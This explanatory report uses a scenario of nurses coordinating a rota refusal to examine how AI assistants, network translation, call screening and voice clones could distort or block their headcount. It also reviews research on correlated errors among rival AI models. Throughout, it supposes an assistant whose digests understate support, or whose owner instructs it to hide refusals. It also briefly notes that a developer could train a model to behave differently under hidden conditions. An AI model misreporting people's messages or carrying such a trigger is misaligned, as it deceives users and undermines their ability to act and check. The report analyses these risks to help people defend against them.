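The speakers' attitudes lasted better than the facts. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep alarming ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. Listeners' views then shifted towards the slant of what they heard. In computer simulations based on these results, a neutral message passed among like-minded people came to reflect the view they started with.

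Other studies disagree about whether negative messages or reassurances have the advantage. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim found that retold news loses factual detail and becomes more opinionated and more negative, according to the American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022). That pattern would favour complaints about the rota over reassurances. By contrast, in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal while a disaster might be approaching, and safe signals spread faster whether or not they were true. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances again spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further after that. Nurses who have been through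 one dispute may therefore be better at spreading a warning in the next, although sending a fixed signal is much simpler than explaining a rota.

Who passes the message on also matters. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) randomly assigned people in a nationally representative American sample to read either a news article or a message someone else had written about it. Those who read the message learned significantly less, unless its writer was knowledgeable and shared their outlook. In that case, they learned the same facts as the article's readers but formed different opinions. A ward representative whom nurses trust and who has seen the count could therefore pass it on much better than a random chain of colleagues.

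Carlson's later book, also called *Through the Grapevine*, reports that about a third of Americans get their information mainly from other people, in conversation or on social media. As news passes from person to person, it becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate, but also more likely to get people to act. This could be dangerous for the nurses, because a rumour that "everyone's refusing" might persuade 90 of them to refuse openly when each wanted far more than that to refuse with her.

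### Less time together

Americans are spending less time socialising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asked about 6,100 people what they had done the day before. Americans socialised for an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. Pandey, in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, traces the trend back twenty years, when the average was about 45 minutes. Among people aged 15 to 24, the average fell from an hour to 35 minutes. The two middle rows of the table use these falls of 22% and 42%.

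Most of the recent change comes from people socialising on fewer days. On an average day in 2025, 30% of people socialised, compared with 38% in 2015. Those who socialised spent nearly two hours on it, slightly longer than in 2015. Having fewer meetings probably reduces word of mouth more than having shorter ones would, because people can pass on a piece of news in a minute once they have met.

If the number of people each person meets has fallen in line with these minutes, news that once took 23 rounds to reach 8 million people would now take 36, or more than 100 among the young. But minutes of socialising are a poor measure of contact. The survey counts socialising only when it is someone's main activity and records meals, work, school, sport and worship under other headings, so two nurses who talk all through a shift add nothing to the average. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend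 time with over their lives?* uses the same survey to show that Americans spend much of their time with coworkers throughout their thirties, forties and fifties.

Face-to-face contact at work is also limited, since 35% of employed people worked at home for at least part of the days they worked in 2025. Nurses on a ward are better placed than most workers to talk in person. A government shutdown stopped the survey's interviews for six weeks that autumn, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not estimate how this affected the figures. The survey doesn't record what people talk about.

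If time on online platforms replaces time in person, face-to-face talk becomes a weaker alternative to an AI intermediary as the intermediary grows. Pandey lists smartphones among the suggested causes of the decline in face-to-face contact, along with remote work, more comfortable homes and the closure of places to meet.

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, has argued against blaming social media for reduced face-to-face contact. He, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing published *Two Tests of Social Displacement Through Social Media Use* in 2019. They first used survey data from 2009 to 2011 on Americans from Generation X and found no drop in direct social contact to match the large number of people joining social networks in those years. They then messaged 116 people five times a day for five days to ask what they were doing. Using social media at one point in the day did not predict less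 face-to-face contact later.

These results are evidence against a simple swap in which each hour online removes an hour in person. They are weaker evidence about the steepest part of the decline, because the people in the survey were in their thirties and the data stop before most teenagers had smartphones. Five days is also too short to reveal a slow change in habits, such as friends gradually giving up their Friday meetings. Hall's evidence makes it unlikely that social media explains the whole decline, but it doesn't show how much AI companions and assistants might add. People who meet less often have fewer chances to compare what they know, whatever the cause.

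### AI in the room

An AI can be present even when people meet in person, because smart glasses contain cameras, microphones and an assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer sees and hears. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's AI glasses, reported in February 2026 that it had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. That is fewer than one pair for every thousand people in the world, so most conversations still happen without them.

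Large meetings, which do the most to create common knowledge, lose this protection first. If a share p of people wear such glasses, the chance that at least one wearer attends a meeting of k people is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 2% of nurses wore them, the chance would be about 4% for a chat between two nurses, 55% for a meeting of 40, and 96% for a meeting of 160.

However, glasses that only listen do not change what the people in the room hear. If the hospitals' management got hold of the recording, it would learn about the refusal early and could prepare for it, but the nurses would still leave knowing how many hands had gone up. (AI meeting notes, which change what people can check afterwards, raise a separate problem about records.)

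Translation earbuds give AI more influence over face-to-face conversation. Apple introduced live translation for some of its AirPods in September 2025, and Google began testing a version for ordinary headphones that December. Sales of the earbuds do not show how many people use the feature. The software transcribes what a speaker says, translates it and reads the result into the listener's ear. A nurse who relies on it hears the speaker through an intermediary that can soften a refusal, even if they are standing a metre apart. She still has more protection than with a translated email, because she can see the speaker's face and a bilingual colleague may notice the mistake. Apple's version translates on the phone, which keeps the conversation off the company's servers, but Apple still supplies the software that chooses the words.

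An AI can also affect a conversation at which no device is present, through what people believed when they arrived. Moussaïd and colleagues described how their participants changed their minds with a simple rule:

new view = old view + s × (what they heard − old view).

They estimated s at 0.45, so a listener moved a little less than halfway towards the message. Their participants were judging the risk of a chemical, but suppose the same rule applies to a headcount. Beth has read in her digests that about 100 colleagues would refuse. Amira tells her the true figure, 240, and Beth's estimate rises to 100 + 0.45 × 140, or 163, which is just enough for her to sign.

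If Beth then gives Carol her estimate of 163, Carol, who has read the same digests, raises hers only to about 128 and does not sign. One retelling has diluted the true figure too much to persuade Carol, although nobody has lied. Beth may not stay convinced either. If she asks her assistant that evening and gives its answer of 100 the same weight she gave Amira's, her estimate drops to about 135. Beth and everyone after her would do better to pass on the exact figure and say who counted it.

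### What the nurses could do in person

The distances between the nurses are much shorter than in a population of millions. Suppose one nurse starts spreading the true count, and everyone who hears it tells two of the 400 at random, who may already know. The share z who eventually hear it satisfies z = 1 − e^(−rz), where r is the number of people each nurse tells. With r = 2, about 80% hear it, including about 191 of the 240 who are willing to refuse. If the nurses meet 22% fewer people, r falls to 1.56 and only about 149 of the willing nurses hear it, two fewer than the 151 they need.

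Even 191 would not be enough if each nurse had heard the figure privately and could not tell who else had. The nurses are also under less pressure to talk than the Egyptians who kept organising in person when their government cut off the internet in 2011.

A meeting would solve more of the problem, but no hospital has enough willing nurses on its own. If they are spread evenly, there are 80 at each site. With a third asleep, at home or on duty, about 53 would come to each meeting and see about 53 hands go up. Each meeting would then have to send a delegate to meet the other two and bring back the total, about 160. A nurse would hear the other hospitals' counts after only two retellings, from somebody she knows and can question, in a room full of colleagues hearing them too. If the delegates agreed to report back on the same day, she would also know that the other two hospitals were getting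 the same news.

The margin is thin, because if 90 or more of the 240 nurses stay away, the total drops to 150 or fewer and none of them gets the number she wanted. Their own low turnout would then make the digests' false picture of weak support common knowledge.

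## Phone calls

A telephone would spare the nurses' delegates the journey between hospitals, since Amira can ring Beth in a minute. Calls have long been a good check on written messages for four reasons. A call is live, so anyone who wants to change Amira's words has to do it while she is speaking. Beth can interrupt and ask her to repeat the figure. Beth also knows Amira's voice. Finally, the phone company has usually been separate from the company whose AI sorts Beth's messages.

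AI products released or tested in 2026 affect all four features, though only on some calls. An AI can transcribe, translate or conduct a call, and only transcription leaves the words people hear unchanged.

### AI inside the telephone network

A mobile phone encrypts a call on its way to the mast, but the carrier decrypts it inside its own network. AI that runs there can process calls from any handset, however old.

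Some of these services add text without changing the speech. GSMA's *Delivering Real-time Translation* (2023) describes a plan by China Mobile to show translated captions during video calls. A viewer who knows a little of the speaker's language can compare the captions with the speech. Deutsche Telekom's call notes work on ordinary voice calls. A business customer says "Hey Magenta" or presses #24, and the network records the call, transcribes it and sends the customer a summary with tasks and appointments. Deutsche Telekom (2026) says it then deletes the recording, the transcript and its own copy of the summary, so the summary on the customer's phone may be the only account left. If it reduces "240 of us will refuse" to "staff raised concerns", Beth can still remember what Amira said, but a colleague she forwards it to has nothing to compare it with.

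The company's planned Magenta AI Call Assistant, which Fulde describes in *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*, would join a call to answer questions, suggest restaurants, check diaries, write a summary or translate. Its suggestions would add a third voice to the conversation, and when it translates, callers would hear the translation in place of each other's words. Telekom promises to process speech only after a customer activates the assistant. But the service needs no software on the phone, so the network presumably has to monitor the call for the words "Hey Magenta".

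In the United States, T-Mobile customers can start Live Translation by dialing \*87\* during a call, and the other person can be on any network. The listener hears the speaker first and then a translation "in the voice of the person you're speaking with". DESIblitz quotes the company's assurance that there is "no censorship or editing". A translation can still be wrong without anyone having edited it, and the small print of T-Mobile's *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026) states that the company does not guarantee accuracy.

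In September 2026 Vodafone and Ericsson tested a similar service with engineers speaking five languages. Jackson (2026) reports in *Vodafone UK and Ericsson trial network level mobile AI language translation* that Vodafone has not said whether or when customers will get it. Le Maistre (2026) explains in *Vodafone trials AI-enabled voice services with Ericsson* that the trial also included software that identifies and removes background noise. This software changes what a listener hears even when both people speak the same language.

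| Service | Who agrees or is told | Whose AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom call notes | The other person must agree first, and everyone hears an announcement | Mistral's model, run by Telekom | In use on business plans since October |
| Magenta AI Call Assistant | The customer opts in, and everyone on the call gets a notice | ElevenLabs | Announced, with no confirmed launch |
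| T-Mobile Live Translation | The customer dials a code and hears a confirmation | Several language models that T-Mobile has not named | Public test |
| Vodafone and Ericsson translation | Only engineers took part | Vodafone's own AI platform, linked to Ericsson's equipment | Trial on a test network |

Accounts conflict on whether the Magenta assistant is live. *Deutsche Telekom's OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (de Looper, July 2026) treats it as part of a live deployment, but an undated page by its supplier, ElevenLabs, describes what subscribers "will be able to" do with it.

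Translation inside the network has nevertheless reached ordinary customers. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Iliad, Ericsson, HPE* (2026) reported on 24 November that the French carrier Free was offering it in ten languages at no extra cost, with a clone of the speaker's voice reading the translation. Free runs the system on its own servers and says it does not record conversations.

Carriers used to transmit calls without interpreting them, but these services put a model between the callers. If Beth's carrier buys its model from the company behind her assistant, a translated call no longer gives her an independent check on the assistant, and she may not be able to find out who supplies the model. Mobile World Live's *T-Mobile US readies AI Live Translation trial* reports that T-Mobile began with two language models, added a third and wants the service to work with any model. The supplier could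 therefore change without the customer noticing. Telekom's carrier runs Mistral's model in its own cloud, which keeps the calls away from the model's maker but doesn't remove any slant the model acquired in training.

Beth also learns less about Amira from a translated call. According to He and colleagues, most of the benefit of face-to-face talk comes from people judging whether a partner will cooperate, and on the telephone Beth has only the voice to judge by. When the call is translated, software generates the tone as well as the words, so it may hide a hesitation or add one.

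She can still check the number itself if she has learned to count in Amira's language, because T-Mobile's service lets her hear Amira say "240" before the translation begins. Samsung's phones, which have their own translation feature, let users give up that check. Samsung's *How to use Phone app* explains how to mute the original voice and hear only the translation.

### AI at either end of the call

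Even if the network does not interfere with a call, an AI may answer it. Deutsche Telekom's *Reinventing the Call Experience* describes plans for a version of the Magenta assistant that deals with unknown callers before the customer picks up. The company's existing Call Check feature shows a warning when a call is probably fraudulent (Telekom Deutschland, 2025). Apple and Google also offer call screening on their phones, in which software asks unfamiliar callers who they are and what they want.

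Screening hardly affects Amira and Beth, who have each other's numbers saved, but it matters much more to a nurse calling people she has never met. Suppose a ward representative has told the 80 willing nurses at her own hospital about the count and now telephones the 160 at the other two. Ten of them have her number saved, and the other 150 calls go to a screening assistant. The refusal needs 151 informed nurses, so at least 61 of those 150 calls must get through. An assistant that turned away 60% of them would let only 60 through and stop the refusal, even if every nurse who got the message knew how many others had. The representative might assume that the nurses she couldn't reach were busy. Real screening tools usually let the phone's owner see who called, but a label such as "possible sales call" could stop the owner from calling back.

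An AI can also place the call. On 24 September 2026 Google introduced Call for Me, which lets its Gemini assistant phone a business to change an order, book a table or move an appointment. Gemini works through any menus, waits on hold and then tells the person who answers that it is an AI calling for a customer (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). The customer can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. Google has limited this early preview to paying US subscribers who own a Pixel 11 and have joined a test version of its phone app.

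Call for Me is for errands, but a tired organiser such as Amira would be tempted to have a similar agent ring forty nurses she works with and ask who would refuse the rota. Each nurse would hear the agent's version of the question, and Amira would probably read its summary of the answers instead of the transcripts. If the agent said it was an AI, the nurses would know they weren't talking to Amira, but not whether it had put her question fairly. If their own assistants answered the calls, the nurses wouldn't hear any of the conversation.

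Calls to organisations are changing faster than calls between friends. Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*, reports that AI agents are replacing Telekom's phone menus and handling a larger share of calls without a human every month. De Looper puts that share at roughly half. A nurse who rings her union's office to check a figure may one day reach a similar system, so she should ask for a named person.

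### Cloned voices

Beth's knowledge of Amira's voice is also a weaker safeguard than it was. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that participants who heard a real recording of someone and a clone of the same person judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Participants correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

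Nadine Lavan and colleagues found much the same in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Their listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones. With such similar figures, an impression that a caller sounds human is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose Beth starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that a call is fake, and she is as good a judge as these listeners. If the caller sounds human to her, the chance of a fake falls to

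(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.62),

or about 9.4%.

These experiments used strangers' voices, and Beth has known Amira for years, so she would probably do better than the participants, at least in a long conversation. But the participants knew that some of the voices might be artificial, whereas Beth would be answering her phone after a night shift. A phone line also removes some detail from a voice. The experiments used cloning tools from 2025 or earlier, and carriers now offer cloning as a convenience.

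A voice clone reproduces only the sound of Amira's voice, so the impostor still has to know what she would say. A stranger would struggle with that, but an intermediary that holds years of her messages could imitate her jokes and ask about Beth's children by name.

### Calling back and agreed questions

If a caller claims to be Amira, Beth can guard against an impostor by hanging up and dialling a number that Amira gave her earlier. Callers can fake the number that appears on Beth's screen, but this does not redirect calls made to the real number. Beth's call therefore reaches Amira, who can tell her that someone else made the first call.

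The check fails if someone else controls where calls to the number go. Criminals sometimes persuade a carrier to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and an owner who controlled the carrier could redirect the number directly. Beth must also have obtained the number independently. If she tells her assistant to "call Amira back", the assistant chooses the number, so she should dial it herself from a paper list or from memory. Even if she dials the right number, an AI that answers Amira's calls may pick up.

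People can check a caller's identity, rather than rely on the phone number, by asking for something an impostor is unlikely to know. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. As Bloomberg reported, the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word for the same purpose.

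The secret must be something the impostor could not have read or guessed. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, anyone with access to his mailbox could have answered. If Beth asks which of twenty wards Amira first worked on, an impostor has a one in twenty chance of guessing correctly. A code word is also no longer safe once the wrong person has heard it, so Amira and Beth should choose several in person and use each one once.

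An impostor can defeat even a perfect secret by telephoning both women, passing Beth's question to Amira and Amira's answer to Beth, and changing only the number of signatures. Beth can stop this attack by calling back, because her new call goes straight to Amira. Calling back doesn't help if the network itself translates calls, because the translation software is then between the two women on every call. The software can translate Amira's answer to the secret question correctly and still get the figure of 240 wrong. Beth would rightly be certain that she was speaking to Amira, which would make her more likely to believe the wrong number.

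| What has gone wrong | Does calling back help? | Does an agreed question help? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses a cloned voice and a faked number | Yes | Yes |
| Amira's number leads to someone else's phone | No | Yes |
| The impostor has read the secret | Yes | No |
| The impostor relays answers between two calls | Yes | No |
| The carrier's translation changes the figure | No | No |
| Amira has the figure wrong | No | No |

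Both checks also depend on Beth remembering to use them. Asking a friend to prove who she is feels rude, and it seems less necessary the more convincing the voice is. The nurses could make it a rule that anyone who receives a figure by phone calls back before passing it on, so nobody would have to accuse a colleague.

### What a plain call can still do for the nurses

Suppose Amira and Beth speak the same language, dial by hand and leave every AI feature off. The services in use in late 2026 start only when somebody activates them, so Beth should hear what Amira said. To change Amira's words secretly, a carrier would have to break its own published terms, or an intruder would have to take over part of its network. The technology is no longer much of an obstacle, since a system that can repeat Amira's sentence in French in her own voice could presumably repeat it in English with one figure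 changed. But it would have to do this without a noticeable delay and handle Beth's interruptions, and the two women might discover the change whenever they met.

A plain call between friends therefore remains mostly independent of the assistant that writes their digests, but it still depends on the carrier, which knows who called whom and can cut them off, as Iranians found in 2026. Using a landline does not rule out an AI assistant on the call, because ElevenLabs says its assistant works on old landlines too.

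Phone calls are worse at creating common knowledge. If the nurses passed the news on by phone, each would know only that the person who called her and the people she called had heard it. The figure could also change as they retold it.

Telephones are more useful for enlarging the three hospital meetings, which would bring together only about 160 of the 240 willing nurses. If nurses at each meeting rang the absent colleagues they knew, and half of them answered and agreed to refuse, the total would rise to about 200. The refusal could then survive 49 people changing their minds, instead of 9. Nearly all of these would be plain calls between friends, who can recognise each other by more than voice.

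The delegates' calls are riskier, because delegates from different hospitals may never have met and an impostor could corrupt the total by imitating just one of them. They should meet beforehand to exchange phone numbers and agree on questions, or ask a nurse who has worked at two of the hospitals to make the call.

The nurses could also put each call to an absent colleague on loudspeaker. Everyone in the room would hear her say she would refuse, and she would hear about fifty people respond, which would be better evidence of her colleagues' support than a figure from one friend. This would fail if the network filtered out the other nurses' voices as background noise.

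## Rival AI vendors as a check

A nurse who doubts her hospital's AI assistant can also ask another company's AI, which is quicker than arranging a meeting and less awkward than ringing a colleague she hardly knows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes users already doing this, asking a second model and then a third when they can't judge an answer themselves.

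A rival vendor can give the nurses an alternative service, offer a second opinion, or expose the first company's misconduct. Each role requires a different kind of independence. The alternative service helps only if it stays up and reachable when the first company's service fails or shuts people out. The second opinion is useful only if the rival makes different mistakes. The rival will expose misconduct only if its interests differ from the first company's and it can get evidence. A rival can be independent in one of these ways but not another. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, for example, but the Cloudflare error of November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time.

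Switching to a rival assistant is harder than opening a new account. The owner of a messaging platform can keep other assistants out, as Meta did on WhatsApp. If only Beth switches, the hospital's assistant still redrafts Amira's messages before they are sent and still writes the digests that everyone else reads. The nurses would have to switch together, which is another coordination problem. They would also need a second opinion to find a reason to switch.

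### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that rival models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

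Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at forecasts instead, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

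A standard formula converts a correlation into a number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors. The result is how many fully independent sources would give an equally reliable average. For Spiro's three models it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one.

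| Correlation of errors | What 3 sources are worth | What 10 are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

As with the brakes that shared a cause of failure, extra sources soon add almost nothing, because the value can never exceed 1/r.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no shift beyond what their movement towards the truth explained. This is only weakly reassuring, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models were, so they had little reason to copy them, while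 nurses asking about a rota may be more trusting.

### Objections to these figures

The models in Spiro's study were forecasting the same events, and this alone makes their errors correlate. Imagine two people who know nothing and pick a probability between 0 and 100% at random for each of many questions, half of which turn out "yes". Whenever the answer is "yes", both have guessed too low, and whenever it is "no", both have guessed too high. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the guesses a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

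(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two people with nothing in common would therefore score almost as high as Spiro's models. His figure of 1.2 still measures how little someone gains by averaging the three forecasts. But that gain is small partly because nobody knew the future, and the figure does not measure how many blind spots the models share. The nurses' question is different because their colleagues' messages already contain the answer.

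*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing forecasts instead of errors. Forecasts from seven models for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved accuracy very little. But well-informed forecasters ought to agree about which team is stronger, so close agreement isn't necessarily a shared mistake. Estimates of quantities that already have an answer are a better guide to shared mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors correlated at 0.59 between different small models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. By the formula, two answers from different models are worth about 1.26 independent ones, and two from the same model about 1.05, so changing vendor helps more than asking the same model again.

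A more general objection is that differences in question difficulty can make models seem to share a weakness when they don't. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and their mistakes are independent within each group. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 30% of the time, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 9% of questions. In fact both are wrong on 13%, because both do worse on the hard questions.

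*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) It used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement between models these estimates left unexplained. Allowing for difficulty shrank the excess agreement substantially, and for some pairs of models made it slightly negative.

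However, the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated, even though they probably have much in common. The correlation appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to measure where models are most alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the leaderboard models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their correlation.

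For someone seeking a second opinion, how often models make the same mistake matters more than why. If Beth's question is hard for every model, three vendors can all mislead her without any hidden dependence between them. If difficulty does explain the shared mistakes, she can be somewhat more confident in a second opinion on an easy question, because it would be close to independent. Whether a message refuses the new rota is usually an easy question, though a tired colleague's sarcasm might make it hard.

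### Tests on 2026 models

The models Spiro tested were one or two generations old when he published, and most of those Kim and colleagues tested were older still. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model judged which of two responses was better for 400 pairs with a known preferred answer, and the models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

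Hossain and colleagues also allowed for the difficulty of each pair, which they estimated from the results of smaller models. The average correlation among the six leading models they tested barely changed on the first set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. This only partly answers the difficulty objection, because pairs that are hard for small models may not be hard for large ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the correlation. If the key is wrong about a pair, every model that judges it correctly counts as having made the same error. The effect is largest for models that make few real errors.

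An average correlation also doesn't show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, a quarter, or none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Voting among the models or picking whichever seemed best could not have produced a correct answer to any of those 17.

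How often every model failed on the same question depended heavily on the question's format. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when he removed the options and had the models answer freely, they all failed on 10 of 79. Lucky guesses explain some of this difference, since with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually guess right. Even so, Beth would do better to ask a yes-or-no question about whether each message refuses the rota than to ask what people are saying about it.

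Some pairs of rivals may be much less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions. Claude's and Gemini's scores were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, while the other eight models' scores correlated at about 0.90. But the raters scored each answer by its closeness to a single reference answer, and those eight models did worse than random ratings would have. The scores may therefore reflect style more than mistakes.

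*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the choice of rival matters. The study looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, so any one of them could largely replace another. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out hurt the combined forecast most because its forecasts differed from the rest. Someone looking for a second opinion should therefore not choose a rival on accuracy alone.

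A second model can also be useful without being very independent, because it only has to catch something the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so some or all of the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its differences from Claude.

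### What people make of several AIs

People can also misread a second opinion. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 participants to make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers all agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, so people might treat well-known chatbots differently.

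Beth could therefore treat three matching answers as near proof, even though three models with errors correlated at 0.56 provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. She could also learn to ignore a useful warning. If she regularly asks five independent assistants that are each right 92% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on about a third of her questions. When a single assistant then tells her that 240 colleagues would refuse, she may dismiss it as another routine disagreement.

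### Shared mistakes and shared intent

These studies all measured unintentional errors, but an AI's owner who steers people gives false answers on purpose. A rival may share the first company's blind spots without taking part in its deception.

Suppose two assistants each misread a yes-or-no question 8% of the time, roughly the error rate of the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, and their errors correlate at 0.56. Both are then wrong on the same question about 4.8% of the time. So when the first assistant misreads a question, the second misreads it too in about 60% of cases, and a user who compares their answers is warned in only 40%. If the first assistant's owner has told it to give a false answer, the second, which has no such instruction, still misreads the question only 8% of the time and so contradicts the false answer in about 92% of cases. An owner could lower that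 figure by lying only about ambiguous messages, which other models also tend to misread.

Rivals are a much better check on deliberate steering than on habits that many models share, such as representing minority views slightly less well in summaries. To stop the nurses, an assistant has to hide at least 90 of the 240 refusals, and a rival has no reason to make an error that large.

The rival is useful only if it reads the original messages. If Beth pastes in her digest and asks whether support looks weak, the rival will work from the digest's figure of 100. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of three models from different companies, chosen so that their training differed as much as possible. Their errors were still not independent because all three read the same retrieved text. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) similarly advises doctors who use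 groups of AI agents not to count an agent that repeats an earlier diagnosis as a second opinion unless it has gone back to the source material.

### Rivals that share a supplier

Two brands can also run on the same model. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, and Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Someone who checked ChatGPT against Copilot might have been asking the same model twice, with different instructions.

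Customers can't always find out when this happens. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the total. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. The match doesn't prove a link, but agreement this close is very hard to explain without one.

How much a shared supplier matters depends on who runs the model. If the second company sends each question to the supplier's servers, the supplier can read it and could change the answer. If the company runs its own copy, as Deutsche Telekom does with Mistral's model, the supplier can influence answers only through training. In both cases the company has less reason to expose its supplier, because doing so would discredit its own product.

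Companies that train their own models may still use much of the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this in theory for models that learn to sort cases into two groups. If a rare kind of case makes up a share p of the population, a training sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every model trained on that sample may then get such cases wrong, however accurate it is otherwise. If p is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of missing them all. Training more models on the same sample doesn't help, but a sample five times as large cuts the chance to 0.7%. If the nurses at one hospital have their own phrase for refusing a shift, and it is missing from all the vendors' training text, every assistant could count those nurses as undecided.

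### Open-weight models on the nurses' own computer

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with a suitable computer can run it. A nurse who does this doesn't send her question to any company, so no company can log it, alter the answer, update the model overnight or close her account. *TriShieldRAG* ran one of its three models locally, which kept the panel working when the budget for the paid services ran out.

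Running the model locally removes the company from the channel but not from the training. If a developer built in a slant, the downloaded copy has it too. The copy does at least stay the same, so outsiders can test it for as long as they like, and an owner can't switch the slant on for the week of a vote and off again afterwards. (A developer could still train a model to behave differently under certain conditions, which is difficult to detect.)

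Small open-weight models also make different mistakes from the leading ones. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and many of their disagreements were their own errors. The table gives rough results for Beth if she uses either kind of model to check an assistant that makes honest mistakes 8% of the time.

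| Second model | Disagrees when the first makes an honest mistake | Disagrees when the first lies on purpose | Disagrees when the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 40% | 92% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 66% | 33% |

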